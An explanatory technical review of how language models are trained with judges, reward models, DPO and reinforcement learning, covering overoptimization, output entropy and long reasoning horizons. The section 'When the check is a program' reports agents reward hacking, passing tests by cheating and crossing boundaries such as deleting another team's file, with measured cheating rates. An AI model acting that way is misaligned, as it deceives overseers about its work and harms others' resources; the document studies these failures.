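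Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training and one from the same model after training. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had picked the trained model's story at random 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were evidently responding to the same differences between stories.

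The method worked better with larger models. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, the trained model's win rate against its original version rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Each model was judged by a copy of itself, so the larger models were better at both judging and writing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training didn't make up for size, though. The 4-billion-parameter model won 1.8% of comparisons with the untrained 14-billion-parameter model before training and 27.9% after.

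Motwani and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. GPT-5.2 judged the stories, and the health scores come from HealthBench.

| Training method | Win rate on stories (%) | Improvement on health questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Added criteria, absolute scores | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6 | not reported |
| Added criteria, comparisons | 73.9 | 14.6 |

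On stories, most of the benefit came from using comparisons instead of absolute scores. On health questions, comparisons added only about 1 point to the gain from introducing criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues think this is because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer. It's much harder to rate a plot's coherence from 0 to 1, but easier to pick the more coherent of two plots. If that's right, comparisons help most on tasks where absolute judgments are least reliable.

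In the health results, a Qwen3 model smaller than the 8B judge improved on the same benchmark when trained on its own judgments, even with absolute scores. So neither self-judging nor absolute scoring always leads to collapse, and something more specific to the Qwen3 8B setup probably caused the collapse there.

Not every measure improved. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but scored them slightly lower than the original model's when it used a rubric (40.0 compared with 40.8). The researchers' order for introducing the criteria wasn't especially good either, since two of three random orders did better on stories. But the human evaluation is good evidence that the stories became more enjoyable, which is close to what we mean by quality in a story.

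### Overoptimization

When the policy was trained on stories using the fixed rubric with absolute scores, its reward rose steadily to near the maximum, but its win rate against the original model fluctuated without consistently improving. The policy was learning to satisfy the judge without getting better at writing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of this problem. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required very many human judgments, so the researchers replaced the human with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. Smaller reward models were trained on its preference labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized against the proxies and measured how the true reward changed.

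They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For best-of-n, the true reward followed a curve of the form

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far optimization has moved the outputs. The number α is how fast true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors eat into that gain. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty in the RLHF objective.)

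The true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and the true reward there is 1.25. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, we can also work out how many answers the model has to write to reach the peak.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
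|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who sees only that number cannot tell that the best point was at 1,400 answers.

A better proxy moves the peak to a larger d. If β falls to 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where the true reward is 2.5. With the original proxy, the gain at d = 5 is zero. The amount of optimization that is best for one proxy can therefore erase all the gain from another. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, but reinforcement learning can reach it with much less computation. The curve for reinforcement learning had a slightly different form, d(α − β log d), which also rises to a peak and then falls.

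The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. According to Motwani and colleagues, Rafailov and others found in 2024 that DPO, which doesn't use one, also makes models worse when it moves them far enough from the starting model.

Training against a proxy can also fail when the proxy judges accurately. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the problem arose because small reward models imitated a larger one imperfectly. Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. Scores on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A perfect judge of plot coherence could produce the same pattern, because a story can become more coherent at the expense of everything else. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps.

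The newer results also show that the peak isn't fixed. Improvement stopped within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued past 1,000 with the changing one. Developers can also stop at the peak if they have a more accurate measure of quality to locate it. Yu and colleagues saved their models every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks, partly because performance tended to decline late in training. The decline was worse with ordinary verifiable rewards than with their rubrics, although gaming the reward isn't the only possible cause.

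### When the check is a program

A program that checks answers isn't affected by fatigue or swayed by a longer or more confident answer, but it checks only what its author thought to include. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on two simple tests per problem produced wrong programs that people found harder to catch. A capable agent can even find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this kind of reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

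Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. These figures include both fooling a scoring program and crossing a boundary to reach a goal, such as deleting another team's file to free up space.

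Agents also cheated in an earlier set of cybersecurity tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted a run as cheating if a model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The true rates may be higher, because the institute used a model to look for cheating, which could have missed some.

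These measurements show that agents do get around programmatic checks, but not that training on such checks taught them to. The differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over the problem. The rate of cheating also depends on the choice of tasks, so a rate from one set of scenarios isn't an estimate of how often a model cheats in everyday use.

Agents' beliefs about what the checker will accept may also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection once other agents had seen it. After an AI reviewer rejected one, 34% of agents still went on to cheat.

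Detecting cheating is itself only partly checkable. Efroni points out that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at it, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. An agent may still find other loopholes.

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy shows why a small loophole can become a large problem. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly 0.1% of the time, passes the tests by cheating 1% of the time, and fails them otherwise. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. Before fine-tuning, the tests are therefore 99% accurate on the model's outputs. The next table shows what happens as β, here the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, gets smaller.

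| | Honest solution (%) | Cheats (%) | Fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.0 | 98.9 |
| Light optimization (β = 0.5) | 0.7 | 6.9 | 92.4 |
| Heavy optimization (β = 0.1) | 9.1 | 90.5 | 0.4 |

After heavy optimization, the same tests misclassify 90.5% of outputs. Honest solutions and cheats earn the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, and the model still cheats ten times as often as it solves the task. If the task were easier and the model started with 10% honest solutions and 1% cheats, heavy optimization would produce about 91% honest solutions and 9% cheats.

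Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on both the task and how hard the model is optimized against the check. A test that is good enough for choosing the best of a few samples may be a poor target for thousands of training updates.

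## Output entropy: how much room there is to improve

Even a perfect check can only be used to select from the outputs a model produces. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no better answer to reward. Training therefore depends on how much the model's outputs vary, and on whether they vary in quality.

Researchers use "entropy" and "diversity" to mean several different things, and findings about one often don't carry over to another.

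### Three kinds of variety

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy of that step is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.39 when four are. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it's about 0.06. Developers usually average this figure over every position in many outputs.

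The same formula applies to whole outputs. Their entropy is the sum of the token entropies along the way, so it depends partly on length. A 1,000-token answer with an average entropy of 0.05 per token has a total of 50, while a 20-token answer with an average of 1.0 has a total of 20. The longer answer varies more overall even though each token is easier to predict. Much of this variation may be in wording, since "408" and "The answer is 408" count as different outputs. To measure variation in substance, researchers group outputs by meaning or solution strategy and measure the spread across the groups.

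The number of acceptable outputs is a property of the task rather than the model.

| | A four-line poem about rain | 17 × 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over next tokens | High at many positions | Low, except at digits the model is unsure of |
| Spread over meanings | Often wide, but narrow if the model has a favorite poem | Almost none if the model can multiply, wide if it guesses |
| Acceptable outputs | A vast number | One answer, in a few wordings |

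High entropy can therefore mean that a model has many good ideas or that it has no idea. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two by splitting the entropy of whole outputs into three parts:

entropy = uncertainty about success + p × (entropy among right outputs) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong outputs)

Here p is the chance of a right output, and the first part is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

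Suppose two models are each right half the time. When model A is right, it always gives the same solution, but its mistakes are spread evenly over eight wrong ones. Model B has eight equally likely correct solutions and always makes the same mistake. Both have an entropy of 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.08 = 1.73. If training removed every mistake without changing the relative frequencies of the correct solutions, model A's entropy would fall to zero and model B's would rise to 2.08.

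### Variety in quality

If a model writes a hundred very different poems and a judge scores them all 7 out of 10, the entropy is high, but the scores provide no basis for training the model to favor one poem over another. A model that alternates between one right answer and one wrong answer has low entropy, even though the reward clearly separates the two.

Reward variance measures this separation. For a given prompt, it's the average squared distance between an output's reward and the model's average reward. It also equals half the average squared difference in reward between two outputs drawn at random.

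If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. The variance is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and about 0.01 when it is right either 1% or 99% of the time. Low variance is a bigger problem at 1%, where the model has nearly everything to gain but almost no signal to learn from, than at 99%, where it has little left to gain.

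As 1/β increases from zero, the ideal RLHF policy's average reward rises at a rate equal to its current reward variance. This is why the same reward helped a model that started at 50% much more than one that started at 1%.

Reward variance also limits how quickly a training run can improve. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by any fixed amount is at least

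constant × V^(−1/3)

where V is the starting policy's reward variance under the reward model, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time, and going from a 50% success rate to 1% roughly triples it. Training can take much longer than this minimum.

Training adjusts a model by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update. When all the model's likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly, so the model stays near its starting point for a long time.

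### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks outputs correctly. If it scores a good answer 0.51, a mediocre one 0.50 and a bad one 0.49, its accuracy is perfect but the variance of its scores is tiny.

Razin and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good output much higher than everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients, which real training estimates from samples, and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output.

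Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it only requires the reward model to rank the answers correctly. A reward model can therefore be excellent at choosing among finished answers and still train a policy slowly.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, treating the scores of a strong public reward model as the true reward. They built five proxy rewards from different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but shrank the differences between scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

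| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) | Accuracy on the existing dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

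The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. A similar effect may partly explain why some of Christiano and colleagues' game-playing agents learned more from human comparisons than from the built-in score.

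After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of the two predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The comparison covered only a few reward models, and the flattened one had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

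Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the proxies, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in other cases of overoptimization. High variance also doesn't help if the rewards differ for the wrong reasons. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward.

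The best reward model in that experiment also depended on which policy it was training. A reward model might separate a weak model's answers clearly but give a stronger model's answers nearly identical scores, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This may partly explain why the multilingual reward model of Wang and colleagues did well on a benchmark but improved a policy relatively little.

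### When every sample fails

In practice, training is also limited because the model learns only from the outputs it samples. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt. If the model is right half the time, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO divides differences in score by their standard deviation, which amplifies small differences but doesn't help when all the scores are the same.

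One of Yu and colleagues' training runs got stuck this way. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none still gave a final answer in the required format. Once nearly every answer failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model never recovered.

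A stronger model can sometimes supply the missing good outputs. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) blends a stronger model's next-token probabilities into the policy's own during generation, mainly where the policy is most uncertain. This makes correct solutions more likely to appear in the sample without making the policy copy whole solutions.

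### How preference training narrows outputs

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of models trained with RLHF and warns that they may lose calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it's right. An early study by Kirk and others found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar prompts but substantially reduced the diversity of their outputs, as Tomihari (2026) recounts in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*.

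The RLHF objective doesn't require this loss of diversity when outputs are equally good. If a hundred poems have equal rewards, the ideal policy leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But the objective magnifies small preferences. If evaluators choose rhyming poems over unrhymed ones 55% of the time, the gap in reward is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by 7.4, so a model that rhymed half the time will rhyme 88% of the time. Readers who narrowly prefer rhyme on average might not want it that often.

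Tomihari measured the narrowing in a Pythia model trained with a reward model's scores. The entropy of the first token fell steadily during training, and the model's outputs became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the original shrank when both could write several answers and keep the best, so part of the improvement came from concentrating on good answers that the original model could already produce.

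In Tomihari's explanation, the model represents many contexts in similar ways internally, so reinforcing a token in one context tends to make it more likely in others. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and rewarding those samples makes them even more likely. This could reduce variety even among outputs that evaluators like equally well.

### Accuracy and variety

On tasks with few right answers, some loss of entropy is unavoidable. Jiang and colleagues calculate the most entropy a policy can have at a given success rate C:

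maximum entropy = −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) + C log K + (1 − C) log M

where K is the number of right outputs within the model's reach and M is the number of wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 outputs are within reach. The next table converts the maximum entropy into an effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy.

| Success rate | One right output | 500 right outputs |
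|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 692 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 529 |

If a model answers an arithmetic question correctly 99% of the time, its answers can hardly vary except in wording. A model that writes good poems just as reliably can still write hundreds of different ones.

Training on verifiable rewards usually reduces entropy very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and token entropy H follow the relation

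R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The experiments covered 11 models and three training algorithms, without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to Cui and colleagues, entropy had fallen by 73% after the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains.

These figures fit the formula well. If entropy starts at 0.5 and ends near zero, a 73% drop should produce about 78% of the total gain, whatever a and b are. The formula also implies that performance can't rise above b − a, the value it reaches when entropy is zero.

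Developers can raise that ceiling, however. Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduced entropy the most. According to verl's *Recipe*, which documents their method in an open-source training library, average scores were 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one. The relation therefore describes how ordinary runs tend to go and doesn't set a limit on how much a model can learn.

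### Which variety disappears

The kind of entropy that training removes also matters. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, trained a Qwen model on mathematics and found that most of the early drop in entropy came from wrong answers. Garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers became rarer, and losing this variety was almost entirely good. Later, more than 99% of token probabilities changed by less than 0.06 at each update, and learning concentrated on a few tokens where entropy was still high.

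Yu and colleagues show why total entropy is a poor guide to how well training is going. They trained Qwen models of two sizes with six versions of reinforcement learning, and the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. Wrong answers generally had higher token entropy than right ones, even among answers to the same questions.

They also sorted correct solutions by strategy. Every trained model they could assess had a smaller effective number of correct strategies than the original, though some lost very little. Two of the methods they tested on the 3-billion-parameter model, GTPO and EP-GRPO, show why this matters. (Both are variants of GRPO.)

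| Model | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in 64 (%) | Effective number of strategies kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 |

On a single attempt, the two trained models look equally good. With 64 attempts, the one that kept more strategies solved more problems, while the other did worse than before training. This difference matters to a developer who plans further training or lets the model try repeatedly, but matters little to a user who asks once. The link between strategies and repeated attempts is tentative, because Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size and used a model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

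Low entropy can also make a model's confidence misleading. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy during training on verifiable rewards were more poorly calibrated.

### Mathematics and creative writing

The kind of task used for training seems to affect whether entropy rises or falls. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, coding, general questions and creative writing. Programs scored the first three, and a language model compared pieces of creative writing in pairs. Training on mathematics or code lowered token entropy on all four tasks, while training on creative writing raised it. The change depended more on the training task than on the task where entropy was measured.

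Li and colleagues suggest that a piece of writing has more points where it could reasonably go in several directions than a calculation, where each step mostly determines the next. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly. They think a model may learn something like a higher or lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens) and carry it over to other tasks.

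As an indirect test, they changed the training temperature. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 for general questions cut accuracy from 51.4% to 13.9%, while lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 for creative writing increased the win rate against GPT-4 from 78.3% to 82.5%. More randomness therefore isn't always better, even on a task with a vast number of acceptable outputs.

These results seem to conflict with the drop in entropy that Tomihari found on general prompts, many of which don't have a single right answer. But the experiments differ. Li and colleagues started with a model that had already been through instruction and preference training, so it may have had less variety to lose. They also used a different kind of reward and measured entropy over whole outputs, whereas Tomihari measured only the first token. So we can't yet conclude that training on open-ended tasks generally raises entropy. Training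 on mathematics and code lowers it much more consistently, though most of the evidence comes from verifiable rewards rather than human comparisons.

### How a right answer can lose probability

DPO has a different problem on tasks with few acceptable outputs. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, so it can improve while both become less likely. For example, if the chosen output's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the gap grows by 3, but the chosen output is now about 7 times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4).

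Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. Two very different policies can then have the same DPO loss on this pair.

| | Chosen (%) | Rejected (%) | All other outputs (%) | Growth in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40 | 10 | 50 | – |
| Policy that learned the answer | 66 | 0.8 | 33 | 3 |
| Policy that lost the answer | 5.4 | 0.07 | 94.5 | 3 |

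When the chosen output loses probability, the effect on the policy depends on how good the other outputs are. If the task is to write a poem, many of them may be as good as the chosen one, so the policy might not get any worse. If the task is to compute 17 × 24, nearly all the lost probability goes to wrong answers, unless it goes to other ways of writing 408.

Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easier way to widen the margin. Raising the chosen answer's probability can add at most log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 in this example, because it can't exceed 100%. Each tenfold drop in the rejected answer's probability adds another 2.3, with no limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that training can minimize the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

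### Nearly identical pairs

The problem is worse when the two outputs are almost the same, such as two solutions that differ in one digit. A formula in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) helps explain why. After one small DPO step, the change in the chosen output's probability is proportional to

‖g₁‖² − g₁ · g₂

where g₁ is the gradient that would raise the chosen output's log-probability and g₂ is the one that would raise the rejected output's. The first term is the push up from the chosen output, and the second is the part of the push down on the rejected output that also affects the chosen one.

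If the two outputs have identical gradients, the terms cancel and the chosen output's probability doesn't change. If g₁ has length 1, g₂ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the result is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the chosen output becomes less likely. Similar outputs share most of their text, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) identified this failure early. It reported that chosen outputs lost probability on common datasets, especially when the two outputs in a pair differed by only a few edits. Its fix, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 2, the policy in the table that lost the answer would have a margin of 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, which is worse than not training at all. DPO-Positive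 did better than DPO even on datasets where the outputs in each pair were quite different.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a second term to the DPO loss that directly rewards raising the chosen output's probability. On the GSM8K math problems, chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO but more likely with the extra term. Over several rounds of generating new pairs and training on them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, though that gain comes from the whole procedure and not just the extra term.

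Imitating the chosen solutions was not enough, because it also made the rejected ones more likely, until the two were almost equally probable. Comparison with a wrong solution therefore adds useful information, but the loss also has to raise the probability of the right one.

Cho and colleagues argue that neither fix is complete. DPO-Positive can still reach its minimum mainly by suppressing the rejected output. With common settings, the term Pang and colleagues add pushes up the chosen output at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, so training becomes mostly imitation and can drift far from the reference model. Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can improve by suppressing the rejected output. In the simple case of a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, this guarantees that the chosen output keeps a set share of its original probability. With their mixing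 setting at 0.5, a chosen output that started at 40% can't fall below 20%.

### Learning from small corrections

Nearly identical pairs can be useful if the loss suits them. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), Lin and Han had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct a model's wrong solutions to math problems with only the necessary changes. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected solutions.

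DPO raised the model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.1 points, from 46.8% to 46.9%. Later in training, the probability of the rejected solutions fell sharply, while that of the corrected ones stopped rising. A loss that separately rewarded raising the probability of the corrected solution and lowering that of the rejected one improved accuracy by 5.3 points with the same pairs.

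The small corrections also worked better than complete solutions written by Gemini. With 2,000 examples and the separate loss, corrected solutions raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while Gemini's own solutions lowered it by 2.7. Training on corrections close to the model's own writing teaches it what to change without also teaching it another model's style.

DPO didn't teach the model much mathematics, even though every pair contained a correct solution. But it slightly improved the model's ability to follow instructions, whereas imitating the corrected solutions made it worse. DPO also greatly improved the model's play at Connect Four, which wasn't in the training data.

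These experiments show that training on correctly labeled preference pairs can fail to make a model much more likely to give the right answer. They don't show that DPO fails on mathematics in general, since the method of Pang and colleagues also uses a DPO loss. The pairs came from known answers and a stronger model rather than human evaluators, and the models tested had up to 8 billion parameters.

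Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it can reward a correct answer directly, but the model has to sample one first. When Lin and Han started GRPO from their trained model, the average score on three mathematics competitions was 7.2 points higher than with GRPO alone. For tasks with few acceptable outputs, making the right answer reasonably likely before online training may matter more than making the reward model slightly more accurate.

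## Reasoning horizon: long chains of steps and a single judgement at the end

Even a model that handles each part of a task well can be unlikely to reach the right answer if the task is long, because it has many chances to go wrong. A task's reasoning horizon includes only steps that depend on one another, where an early mistake spoils the later steps.

A task's horizon depends on how much its later steps rely on earlier ones, not on its length or the time a person would need. A half-page proof may have a longer horizon than a 5,000-word travel essay, because one false line in the proof invalidates everything that rests on it, while a dull paragraph about the airport doesn't ruin the one about the food. Sorting 300 contracts by whether they mention arbitration might take a person a week, but each contract is a separate small task.

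Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, distinguish tasks with a known number of dependent subproblems from tasks such as competition mathematics, where nobody has marked the steps. Counting steps in the unmarked tasks takes some judgment, and a strong model may do in one step what takes a weaker model five. The researchers therefore call a task long for a given model if it has more dependent steps than that model can reliably get right.

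### How errors compound

A model that gets each step right with probability p completes all H steps with probability p^H, if its mistakes are independent and it can't recover from them.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each step is 95% reliable and a task takes 100 steps, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only about 9% of the time. Otherwise, all 16 attempts fail and receive the same pass-or-fail reward, so there is no reward variance to learn from.

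Small improvements in per-step reliability also compound. Raising it from 95% to 99% makes success on a 100-step task about 60 times as likely. Success rates on long tasks can therefore stay near zero for a while and then rise very quickly.

Recovering from mistakes matters just as much. If the model notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, per-step reliability rises from 95% to 99.5%, and success on 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. An agent that can run its code after every change has more chances to catch mistakes than a model writing a proof without a proof checker.

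Comparisons have an advantage over pass-or-fail checks when success is rare, because an evaluator who can recognize partial progress can prefer whichever failed attempt got further.

### Finding the step that mattered

A single judgment on a long output doesn't show which steps helped or hurt. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that applying the final verdict to every step can reinforce useless steps in successful attempts and discourage useful steps in failed ones.

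Averaging over many attempts solves the problem, but slowly. Suppose an output's score is the sum of 100 steps, each worth 1 point if done well and 0 otherwise, and the model does each one well half the time. Doing one step well adds 1 point, but the other 99 steps give the total a standard deviation of about 5 points. It takes about 200 attempts with that step done well and 200 with it done badly before the difference in average score is twice its standard error. With 10 steps, about 18 of each are enough.

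### The cost of judging long work

If checking a step takes a minute, comparing two 100-step outputs takes more than three hours, and collecting 40,000 such comparisons takes about 130,000 hours. Evaluators' mistakes also compound over many steps, so someone who wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps will find fault with 63% of flawless 100-step solutions.

Knowing the correct answer removes most of the work of checking a solution. Without it, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out. Judging the whole solution then takes about as much work as marking where it goes wrong.

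Judging each step separately doesn't always help, because its value can depend on what comes later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that asks the user for more details instead of answering. An evaluator can't easily tell whether that was the better choice without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the information.

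### Feedback on outcomes and on steps

Outcome feedback scores only the finished output, while process feedback scores each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The solutions they annotated averaged about six steps.

Training a model only on whether its final answers were right produced right answers about as often as training it to imitate human step-by-step solutions, but with less reliable reasoning. The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of problems wrong, and the model trained on human solutions got 22.3% wrong. These error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8% when a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions. When the final answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake 12.4% of the time for the outcome-trained model and 4.4% of the time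 for the model trained on human solutions.

That comparison doesn't separate the effect of process feedback from the effect of imitation. In a closer test, two models started from the same imitation-trained model and then went through reinforcement learning. One used a reward model trained on outcomes, and the other used a reward model that had also learned from human labels on individual steps. The first model got 12.7% of problems wrong and reached 3.4% of its correct answers through flawed reasoning, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the second, so the step labels seem to have added nothing.

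One possible reason is that the outcome-trained reward models had partly learned to judge steps. Their scores agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the outcome labels they had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for process feedback on harder mathematics. They trained a reward model on 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. When choosing among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, this model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

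The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison that varied only the type of feedback. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so they used their large reward model to provide the labels. Process feedback produced the better reward model at every dataset size.

However, the experiment used these reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The result shows that step labels produce better reward models for hard problems, but not that they're necessary for training the model that writes the solutions.

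### When a single judgment is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome feedback isn't fundamentally harder to learn from. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each past attempt and has to work out the reward for each step. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log N / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, and N is the number of reward functions the learner is choosing between. C measures how much more often the policy takes any particular action in any particular situation than the data do. If C and N stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. That is expensive, but much better than a requirement that doubles with every extra step.

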